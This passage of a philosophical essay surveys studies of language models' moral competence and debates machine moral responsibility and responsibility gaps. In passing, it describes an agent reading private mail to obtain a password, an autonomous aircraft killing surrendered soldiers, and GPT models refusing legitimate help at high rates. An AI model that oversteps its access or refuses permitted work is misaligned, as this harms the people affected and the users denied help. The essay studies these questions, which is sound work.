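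Two older projects illustrate the limits of comparing models with people. Delphi, a 2021 system, modelled common moral intuitions. *Discerning What Matters* likens this to predicting how people answer arithmetic questions, where a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller. In 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reported that a model's moral evaluations were of higher quality than people's, but that the model still failed the test because people could tell which answers came from a machine.

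Only two of the 69 papers surveyed let a model act in a changing situation, so people who judge moral agents by their conduct have less evidence about models than the number of papers suggests. However, a survey of methods can't show that models lack moral competence.

### Finding the facts that matter

The two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov and colleagues, tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant facts themselves. They used six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Models and people read short stories, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and named any further information they would want. Other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

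In the first experiment, 590 assessors judged answers to twelve stories from published datasets. The researchers gave each model a strength β relative to the human answers, which makes the model's chance of winning a comparison with a human answer

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so assessors would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

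The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories that avoided morally loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now had a β of −0.35 for identifying relevant features, which corresponds to winning 41 per cent of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people at this task, but the other three models did not. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

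The published stories probably made the task easier for the models. But the second set of stories was new, contained more unnecessary detail and used plainer words, so we can't tell from the experiments which change caused the decline. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a larger test of more recent models, without naming them individually. His group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They asked models to list the relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The lists stayed much the same, although a model with only half a billion parameters failed badly. Lazar thinks that finding the relevant facts in short texts is basically solved,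 but allows that the test may be too easy. The test also compares each model only with itself, so a model that missed the same crucial fact both times would still appear robust.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an apparently conflicting result from the same year. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Zhu and Lazar reused distractors from that study. Both results could be right, because a model might list the same facts each time but weigh them differently after reading something sad.

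The newer result favours functionalists over anyone who thinks that a trained program can't notice what matters morally. But it doesn't resolve McDowell's worry about unfamiliar cases, because the writer of a story of a few hundred words has already selected which details to include. Video involves less of this selection, and vision models did far worse than people in a 2025 test of norms in first-person video. Lazar's group has since labelled 190 clips for its own test but hasn't yet drawn firm conclusions from it.

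### Comparing models with philosophers

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) is a benchmark that scores both a model's reasoning about a dilemma and its conclusion. Philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each case, such as whether it considers a particular person's interests, and another model checks which criteria an answer meets. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, reports that models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those for logical reasoning. The review concludes that models have learned what defensible moral conclusions sound like but not the processes that lead people to them.

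Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote an essay, which needn't mention every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists they covered in 100 cases:

| Model | Coverage by the model's own list (%) | Original essay score (%) |
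|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models could name more considerations than their essay scores indicated. But Mistral 7B covered more considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored almost 18 points lower. Naming considerations seems to be much easier than using them. A general item such as "considers who could be harmed" would fit almost any dilemma, so comparing a model's list for one dilemma with the philosophers' list for another would be a useful control.

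Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. They used GPT-5.4 to propose more general versions and a second model to review them, which changed 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria. The average essay score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some increase was inevitable because more general criteria are easier to meet, and it isn't clear how much of the rest came from correcting unfair criteria. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

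Other comparisons rely on readers' judgments of moral advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. UAB mentions findings that many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times. Such preferences show that the answers are persuasive, but Lazar points out that length and style often sway raters.

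In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models showed stronger cognitive biases than people when making moral decisions. Ahmad and Takemoto's study of 52 models, which MINT Lab describes, also found exaggerated preferences. In dilemmas about driverless cars, people scored about 0.6 and GPT-4 more than 0.9 on a measure of how strongly they preferred to save one group over another.

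Language models' good essays and lists support the view that conduct is enough, especially Moor's version, in which a robot must justify its decisions. Their exaggerated biases are consistent with the suspicion that they copy people, since a copy may exaggerate the most common features of the original, but the biases could also come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Neither kind of evidence settles whether models have moral competence, because a biased judge is still making judgements.

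### Whether models apply the values they state

Somebody who really holds a value should apply it to particular cases. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long out of date, do this, using one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete wrongs. According to MINT Lab, the models' answers to the first questionnaire accounted for between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in their answers to the second, compared with between 17 and 38 per cent for people.

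The reasons models give also depend on whether they give them before or after answering. Samway and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. Models that reasoned before answering appealed more often to duties, while models that explained an answer afterwards appealed more often to consequences. At least some of these explanations may therefore misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

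Lazar's group has a more demanding test of coherence. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements in increasing order of importance. A ladder might run from saving one patient to saving a thousand. They then had models choose between each statement and unrelated ones, such as repairing a school. A coherent model should choose the statement about patients more often as the number of patients grows. The models almost always put the seven statements in the right order when they saw them together, but the best models scored only between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence in their choices. GLM 4.5 Base, a model without assistant training, scored 10 per cent. Coherence was higher for topics close to the models' training, so Lazar suspects, but hasn't yet tested, that their apparent character may not extend far beyond it.

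Whether models act morally is a further question, because a person can know what is right and not do it. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' understanding of morality far exceeds their moral behaviour. A model might tell a user that reading a colleague's private mail is wrong, then read it while working as an agent because it needs a password to finish a task. A direct test would first ask the model to judge the case and later put it in the same situation without mentioning ethics, but most existing evidence is less direct.

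Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, along with requests that a model should refuse. In Lazar's summary, the GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, Grok was willing to help with many of each, and Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar thinks this is due to the companies' training methods, not a lack of ability. If a model can explain why a rule is absurd but still refuses to help anyone avoid it, the explanation evidently doesn't guide its conduct.

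An early experiment showed that moral knowledge can affect a machine's actions. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used a model's knowledge of common-sense morality to steer agents in text-based games. The agents behaved immorally 39 per cent less often and did just as well at the games. They used this knowledge only because their designers had built it into the system.

If a language model acts against the moral judgments it states, that is weak evidence that it only imitates moral reasoning. Weak-willed people also act against their stated judgments, and we don't say that they fail to understand what they should have done.

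### Looking for moral reasons inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. They can copy a component's activity from one prompt to another, or remove it, and see whether the answer changes. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own explanation, because the researchers change a possible cause and observe the effect.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the components that produce moral verdicts in 14 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and recorded whether each model was more likely to continue with a word like "justified" or one like "wrong". In each model, they found ten attention heads (components that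 bring in information from earlier words) that influence moral answers.

The heads had about as much influence when a model judged whether a shortcut was unwise, a remark was rude or a mural was ugly as they had in moral cases, so they aren't specifically moral. Liga and colleagues divided the heads' share of the effect in moral cases by their share in these other cases and got 1.00 if the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 if it didn't. Moral verdicts still depend heavily on the heads. In 400 scenarios from another benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten heads chosen at random.

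The models could also identify which cases were moral. When prompted to classify what kind of matter a phrase was about, they gave the same answer as human annotators 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But when the researchers removed the internal direction that carries this information, moral verdicts weakened by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. These seven models therefore represent theft as a moral matter, but their verdicts on it hardly depend on that classification.

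This doesn't prove that the models are imitating moral judgement. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate ability for moral judgement or use a general ability to evaluate conduct. If the ability is general, the models resemble people. Moral competence requires that considerations such as harm and consent cause the verdict, and a component that responds to both theft and rudeness might still respond to theft because theft does harm.

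Another method is steering, which *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to test whether moral concepts inside a model affect its behaviour. Researchers add a vector to the numbers that represent the text at some point in the model:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original list of numbers, *v* is a direction associated with a concept, and α sets how strongly the researchers push in that direction.

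If a "Kantian" vector makes a model's answers more Kantian, researchers may conclude that they have found its Kantian reasoning. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. They made Kantian and utilitarian vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, and scored every answer from 0 to 1 on its use of each theory. They then calculated

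selectivity = change in the target theory's score − change in the rival theory's score

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.10 and the utilitarian score by 0.09. Its selectivity is only 0.01, so it makes the model use ethical theory more but barely steers it towards Kant's theory in particular.

The real vectors behaved much like this. In the main experiment, which used eight dilemmas, their average selectivity stayed below one twelfth, the smallest effect Xu and Sun had decided to count as useful. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors sometimes produced the same answer word for word. Telling the model in ordinary language to apply one of the theories gave a selectivity between 0.75 and 1. The models can therefore distinguish the theories, but the vectors mostly encode a request to apply some theory or other.

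Functionalists have the most to gain from this research, because it examines what a model's internal states do. But the results so far come from small models that completed a phrase or wrote a short answer, and larger models that reason at length may work differently. Even a complete account of how moral considerations cause a model's verdicts wouldn't answer Véliz's objection about feeling.

### Whether people would pass the same tests

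People would fail some of these tests. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the tasks, even though the researchers had selected the best answers from both groups. In the study of abstract values and concrete judgements, people's values explained at most 38 per cent of the variation in their judgements. Many people might also call the half-brother case incest at first.

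An even stricter standard would require people to report the real basis of their verdicts. Mikhail points out that people often can't do this even for trolley cases. If moral competence always required an accurate explanation, few people would have it. A model's inaccurate explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks competence, although the explanation is useless as evidence.

Lazar considers the objection that he demands more coherence from models than from people. He replies that institutions and other people keep human inconsistency in check, and that human limitations needn't set the standard for machines. This is a good reason to hold a model to a higher standard before relying on it, but not to say that an incoherent model has no moral competence, unless we are willing to say the same of incoherent people.

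The same score can still mean different things for a person and a model. Someone who handles the half-brother case well has read a tiny fraction of the moral commentary that a model has learned from, so she is less likely to be repeating an answer. People have also usually shown in other ways that they respond to moral reasons, for example by keeping promises when it was inconvenient. A fair comparison would use the same new cases for people and models and take into account what else is known about each.

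### Results that would count for and against competence

Suppose a hospital uses a model as an agent to order supplies, and it has to read a ward's messages to do this. One message shows that a patient has withdrawn her statement asking staff to treat her during a relapse even if she refused. Another shows that a nurse who hasn't heard about the withdrawal is preparing the patient's injection. Nobody has asked the agent about ethics, and it can alert the nurse.

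The strongest current models would show evidence of moral competence if they alerted the nurse in many new situations like this one, about as reliably as experienced staff with the same messages. They should stop alerting the nurse if the patient had renewed her statement, but not if the messages arrived in a different order. Researchers should also be able to change the agent's decision by altering its internal representation of the withdrawal. As a control, they could alter its representation of some other change in the patient's records, which should affect the decision much less. An agent that passed these tests would meet Haas and colleagues' definition of moral competence and provide some evidence of moral understanding in Semler's sense, but it might still have no feelings.

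It would count against competence if the agent cited the withdrawal as its reason but made the same decision when researchers removed the withdrawal from the messages, and a different one when they changed only the wording. One such failure wouldn't prove much, because people also make up reasons after the fact. But if the strongest models kept failing this way across many cases, even with plenty of time to reason, the best explanation would be that they were imitating moral reasoning.

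## Whether a computed or designed mind can be morally responsible

If moral cognition is computation, a nurse who neglects a patient does so because her brain carried out a certain procedure. Some people will conclude that she couldn't help it and isn't to blame. A robot nurse may seem even less blameworthy, since engineers also chose its procedure. This additional excuse relies on the robot's design rather than on computation.

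### Computable choices and determined choices

An event is determined if the past and the laws of nature allow only one outcome. Being determined does not imply being computable, or vice versa.

Menace, the matchbox machine that plays noughts and crosses, follows a simple algorithm in which one step is to draw a bead at random. If the draw is truly random, the past doesn't determine the next move. A brain could also follow a procedure with truly random steps. Its choices wouldn't be determined, even though a Turing machine that received the random results as input could do the same work.

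Conversely, imagine a world whose laws make a lamp flash once a second. The *n*th flash is green if the *n*th computer program eventually halts and red if it doesn't. Only one sequence of colours is possible in this world, so every flash is determined. But no algorithm could produce the sequence, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

An algorithm for moral judgement therefore wouldn't prove that anyone's judgements are determined. But random steps wouldn't make people more responsible. Sparrow (2007) points out in *Killer Robots* that randomness alone doesn't support a claim to autonomy. If a random event in the nurse's brain settled whether she checked on her patient, she would hardly have more control over what she did.

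The master's thesis *You are not Special* argues that human moral agency, including enough autonomy to be responsible, is an algorithmic process that a machine could in principle carry out. If the thesis is right and people are responsible, running an algorithm doesn't rule out responsibility. But someone who doubts that people are responsible could accept that human moral agency is algorithmic and conclude that neither people nor machines are responsible.

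### Responding to reasons in a deterministic world

Suppose the brain is a deterministic computer, so that the nurse's choices are both computable and determined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, incompatibilists believe that if determinism is true, nobody has ever had free will, and compatibilists deny this. The article warns against confusing this dispute with the question of whether determinism rules out moral responsibility. Semicompatibilists, for example, think that people could be responsible in a deterministic world even if they weren't free.

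The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this kind in 1998. They argue that a responsible person needs "guidance control", which means that the process behind her act responds to reasons and is her own.

Suppose the nurse skips a patient's midnight check to finish a film. We can test whether she was responding to reasons by asking what she would have done in other circumstances if she had made decisions in the same way. Perhaps she would have gone if the patient had suffered a seizure that evening. Fischer and Ravizza require that, when deciding in this way, she would recognise a coherent range of reasons, including moral ones, and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. If a hypnotist had made her stay in her chair whatever happened, she would fail this test.

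Determinism doesn't prevent her from passing the test. She would always watch the film in exactly the same circumstances, but passing depends on what she would do in different ones. A deterministic program can also pass, because it can give different outputs for different inputs.

The test may be too easy to pass. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a man whose agoraphobia keeps him at home even on his daughter's wedding day, although he would leave if the house were on fire. He can act on one strong reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. A robot that would abandon its schedule only for a fire might similarly pass the test with little control over what it does.

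Incompatibilists object that the nurse isn't the ultimate source of her choice. Her genes and upbringing explain why she cares so much about films, and events before her birth explain her genes and upbringing. Some incompatibilists think that determinism is false and that people are sometimes free. The philosopher Derk Pereboom doubts that this helps, because if nothing about the nurse settles an undetermined choice, she doesn't control how it turns out.

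Pereboom allows that people might have enough control if they could start new chains of events without earlier events causing them to do so. But he thinks this conflicts with our best physical theories. According to the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he concludes that nobody has the relevant kind of free will, and that life without it wouldn't be devastating and might even be better. His argument doesn't support blaming people while excusing machines.

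### Professor Plum and Ernie

Pereboom also has an argument that starts from manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out. A man called Plum murders someone called White. In each of four cases, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility, including responding to reasons:

1. Neuroscientists cause each of Plum's decisions by stimulating his brain.
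2. They program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and he lives a seemingly normal life until the murder.
3. Strong indoctrination in childhood gives him the same way of reasoning.
4. He grows up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case. He sees no relevant difference between the first case and the second, because it shouldn't matter whether the scientists intervened a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He also sees no relevant difference between the later cases. He argues that the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in the first three cases is that causes beyond his control determined what he did. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

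Mele's zygote argument has only one manipulator and one intervention. In a deterministic world, a being called Diana knows all the laws of nature and everything about the present. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie is reasonable and self-controlled, and he does what she planned. If he isn't responsible, it is hard to see why anyone else in a deterministic world would be, since causes that existed before conception fix everyone's acts in the same way.

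Diana doesn't interfere with an existing person, so she resembles an engineer more than the scientists who stimulate Plum's brain do. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, accordingly argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible. They note that if critics say robots lack a capacity, engineers can promise to add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant for the sake of argument that robots have consciousness, emotions and the ability to examine their values. They argue that the robots' history would still be a problem, because people engineered these capacities.

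Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, say that theirs isn't an argument against determinism. They think a person can be autonomous in a deterministic world if her choices come from goals and values that are authentically hers. They therefore need a difference between design and an ordinary human past that explains why only design prevents autonomy.

### Whether an agent's history matters

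Compatibilists disagree about whether moral responsibility depends only on what a person is like when she acts, as non-historical accounts hold, or also on how she came to be that way, as historical accounts hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the non-historical view with weight, which depends only on an object's present state. It illustrates the historical view with a sunburn, which has to come from the sun, and a genuine dollar bill, which has to come from the right authority.

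Harry Frankfurt defends a non-historical account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible if they wholeheartedly identify with the desires that move them, even if a manipulator gave them a new character. Semler imagines a visitor called TJ, who speaks English and interacts with people, and asks whether our view of TJ's moral agency should change if we learned that TJ came from a laboratory or a magician's spell. On Frankfurt's account, this discovery alone wouldn't matter.

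Mele's story of Ann and Beth supports historical accounts. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. The dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he has scientists secretly give her Ann's values, and afterwards she works as hard as Ann and is glad to do so. Many people think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth isn't, even though they now have the same values.

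The philosopher Gary Watson found that history affects people's reactions to real crimes too. Robert Harris murdered two boys and was astonishingly callous afterwards. But when readers learn that his life consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and imprisonment, many become ambivalent about blaming him. Frankfurt could say that Harris's past matters only as evidence of an impairment he still had at the time of the murders. This would explain some of the ambivalence, but it works less well for Beth, since the story gives her no impairment that Ann lacks.

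A historical account doesn't automatically rule out designed agents. Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible when scientists manipulate his adult brain, because the process behind his decisions isn't his own. But he thinks Plum can be responsible in the second case, and that Ernie can be too, because neither had earlier values for anyone to override.

If Fischer is right, building a robot needn't undermine its responsibility, but secretly retraining it later might. Suppose a robot nurse has learned to care about patients' privacy, and its manufacturer replaces this value overnight with a desire to collect data. If the robot was already a moral agent, it would be in much the same position as Beth. The comparison would not hold if the robot had no values of its own before the update, because the update would not have overridden any.

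### Designers as the source of what a machine does

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) looks for a historical condition that Ernie fails and ordinary people meet. Under the proposed condition, "Agentless Sources", someone isn't responsible for an act if another agent's action is the act's causal source. The causal source is roughly the cause that the act most reliably depends on.

When a woman travels home, the causal source is usually her own decision, because she would have stayed if she had decided to. But Diana is the source of what Ernie does. Gudmunsen counts only other agents as sources that excuse, because natural causes don't seem to excuse people in the same way. A pothole might be the most reliable cause of a crash, but a driver who wasn't paying attention is still responsible. The other agent need not have intended the act.

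Gudmunsen argues that ordinary people meet this condition even though parents and teachers influence them. Other people are the source of only some of their actions, and most of the rest come from their own decisions, chance, or evolved drives such as hunger. Designers, however, shape nearly everything about a machine. If conditions changed, they would adjust the design to achieve the same purpose, just as someone designing a golf ball for the Moon would use denser material. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system is responsible, including those built with ordinary machine learning. But a machine that evolved without such close control might be, because evolution isn't an agent.

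One difficulty is a variant of Mele's story in which Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to give her Ann's values. No other agent is involved, so Gudmunsen accepts that she can be responsible. But she had no more say in this change than in the one the scientists caused. Only the scientists wronged her, which may explain why the two cases feel different, but not why she should be less to blame for what she does afterwards when scientists caused the change.

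Designers may also not be the causal source of everything a machine does. Gudmunsen says the details of a designed agent's actions trace back to its design, and gives the example of a machine that can't fly or breathe. These limits explain what the machine doesn't do. If a robot warns a nurse about a wrong dose, and would have stayed silent had the dose been right, the warning seems to depend on the robot's assessment of the dose much as the woman's journey depends on her decision. Engineers who could predict and correct each assessment would resemble Diana, but engineers who only built a robot that can learn about doses would not.

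### A designed machine and a child

Davenport's comparison of a robot with a child gives a reason to doubt that outside influence always undermines responsibility. An example from Hakli and Mäkelä fits the comparison. A boy adopts the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question these values, gives them up and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, use the example to ask whether anyone could imagine a robot doing this.

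If a robot could do the same, its new values would seem to be as much its own as the son's are his. The son also seems responsible for at least some of the killing he did before he changed his mind, which is why he wants to make amends. Perhaps responsibility depends more on being able to question one's values than on having already done so. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a child comes to own the process behind her decisions partly by learning to see herself as a fair target of blame. A machine might learn this too.

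However, designers usually have more control than parents. A child has a temperament that nobody chose, and meets friends and teachers who disagree with her parents. A company can test a machine, find that it questions its instructions too often, and train it again until it stops. Bartek Chomanski, whose work Gudmunsen discusses, imagines artificial servants whose makers give them an overwhelming desire to attend to human needs. The servants may be able to reflect on this desire, but they will almost certainly never choose another career.

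Chomanski argues that making such servants is manipulative. That may be a good reason not to make them, but it doesn't show that they can't be responsible for anything. If a woman's parents manipulated her into becoming a nurse, she may still be to blame for stealing drugs from the ward.

The difference in control is also a matter of degree. Gudmunsen accepts that people indoctrinated from birth by their parents or a cult will probably not be autonomous in many of their actions, and so not responsible for them. A historical condition that excludes closely controlled machines will therefore also exclude some humans.

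### Whether a machine has to be punishable

Sparrow's objection to holding machines responsible depends on what people could do to them afterwards. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be responsible in three steps:

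1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment.
2. To be punishable, an agent must be able to suffer.
3. A machine that can't suffer therefore can't be morally responsible.

Sparrow considers stopping the machine's wages, locking it up, sending shocks to its damage sensors and destroying it. None of these would count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. They would have to feel they had seriously wronged it if they later discovered it was innocent. Sparrow believes machines will never meet this condition. If one did, he adds, its destruction in war should trouble people as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

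Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them. The comparison shows that something can be more than a mere tool but less than a full moral agent. Although children can suffer, on Sparrow's account they aren't fit for punishment because they don't understand the full moral significance of what they do. If a machine did understand the full moral significance of its actions, the comparison would give no reason to excuse it.

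Blame also needn't involve suffering. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose through carelessness, her colleagues may ask her to explain herself, expect her to put things right, and stop trusting her with certain drugs. She will probably feel bad, but these responses have other purposes. Her colleagues could make the same demands of a robot that understood what it had done. The demands would be appropriate, whether or not they hurt the robot, because it had acted badly for reasons it could have resisted.

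Sparrow could reply that this is only a way of managing the robot, and he would have a point, since people also retrain spam filters without blaming them. In the essay from The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that future social robots will be more like people in this respect. To act successfully among humans, including in war, they would need to form and revise beliefs and values, learn from experience and act intentionally. Such a robot might change its conduct because it accepted a criticism, not just because somebody adjusted its settings. Cogley's argument shows what a useful robot would need, but engineers would still have to build one.

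The disagreement partly depends on what responsibility is. If responsibility means deserving to suffer for wrongdoing, Sparrow is right that only a being that can suffer can be responsible. Pereboom denies that anyone deserves to suffer, but he still thinks it makes sense to confront wrongdoers to protect others, repair relationships and help the wrongdoers improve. A machine without feelings could be responsible in this forward-looking sense if criticism could improve its judgement.

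### Which combinations are consistent

The main views about determinism and history give different answers for a normal adult and for a designed machine with the same mental capacities, assuming that the choices of both are determined:

| View | Normal adult | Designed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's non-historical account | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Fischer's historical account | Can be responsible | Can be responsible if the process behind its decisions is its own |
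| Gudmunsen's Agentless Sources | Can be responsible | Usually not responsible |
| Pereboom's scepticism | Doesn't deserve blame | Doesn't deserve blame |

All of these views are consistent with the belief that moral cognition is computation. Someone who agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer can add that requirement to any of them, and would then excuse any machine that feels nothing, whatever its origin.

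One can also consistently hold that the human nurse and a robot nurse are both moral agents. The human nurse is no less responsive to reasons because a robot is too, just as she is no less an agent when another competent nurse joins the ward.

It is inconsistent to excuse a robot merely because causes outside its control made it what it is and still blame a person, since causes outside her control made her what she is too. Someone who wants to treat them differently could point to how closely the robot's designers controlled its values. They would then have to excuse a person whose parents had controlled her values as closely, or find another difference between her and the robot.

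## Who answers for what a machine decides

When a machine causes harm, people want to know who is to blame, who will explain what happened, who will pay for it and who will stop it from happening again. If the machine were a responsible moral agent, it might deserve some of the blame. But nobody has shown that any existing machine is one. Some philosophers argue that the people who make and use learning machines may not be responsible for what the machines do either.

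### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. Like Fischer and Ravizza, he thinks that a responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by describing what the machine will do. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

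Sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine decides. Radio signals take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a technician who steers a vehicle there through a sandstorm isn't to blame if it falls into a hole. Matthias imagines a vehicle that instead steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing.

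The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for that behaviour.

If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with this gap in responsibility. He adds that better engineering can't remove the mistakes. An elevator system that learns by trial and error has to try bad strategies to find good ones, and it may make an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting.

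### Whether anyone is to blame for what nobody predicted

The second step is plausible if it means that nobody can predict each decision, but people are often responsible for harm they couldn't predict in detail. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but he is to blame for the crash because he knew that driving drunk was dangerous. The maker of an elevator that learns by trial and error likewise knows that the elevator will sometimes make bad choices.

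Matthias replies that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. But someone can be responsible for taking a risk without having a guarantee about the outcome. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning.

He also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. The manufacturer may not have foreseen the galloping, but could have limited the robot's speed whatever its gait. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Someone can have control over a machine without being able to predict what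 it will do. For example, an engineer who can't predict which website a program will visit can still disconnect it from the internet.

A machine may still cause harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even though its makers tested it carefully, limited what it could do and warned its users. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody is to blame for such harm, but deny that this is a new problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. In their view, society should reduce the total risk from a technology and keep the risk to each person as low as feasible. If it does both, the remaining accidents aren't a moral problem, even if they are nobody's fault.

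In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that this argument comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but part of the dispute is whether anyone can set a similar standard for AI.

Other philosophers are more optimistic. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with new technology. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges pessimists to say more precisely when gaps occur and why they would matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons why gaps would matter. If designers and operators can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who are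 angry about an accident may also look for a scapegoat.

### Blame, explanation and prevention

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has been too narrow because "responsibility" has several meanings, and a machine may cause a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in another. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability** is being to blame for a wrong, because of what one intended, knew or could control.
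- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people in some circumstances. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, even if the diagnosis is correct.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of public agents to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question them and pass judgement. This becomes harder when a government leaves decisions to software from a private company that won't disclose how it works.
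- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Engineers may not realise that they have this duty, or may lack the training or motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Even if it succeeds, the makers of a learning machine may still have to explain what the machine did and prevent it from doing the same again. Legal liability is a separate question, because courts can order a company to pay for harm that wasn't its fault.

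Gaps in responsibility can also exist without learning machines. In a large organisation, so many people may contribute to a decision that nobody is clearly to blame for it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes this problem worse by adding more contributors and a process that few of them understand.

### The Medicare portal

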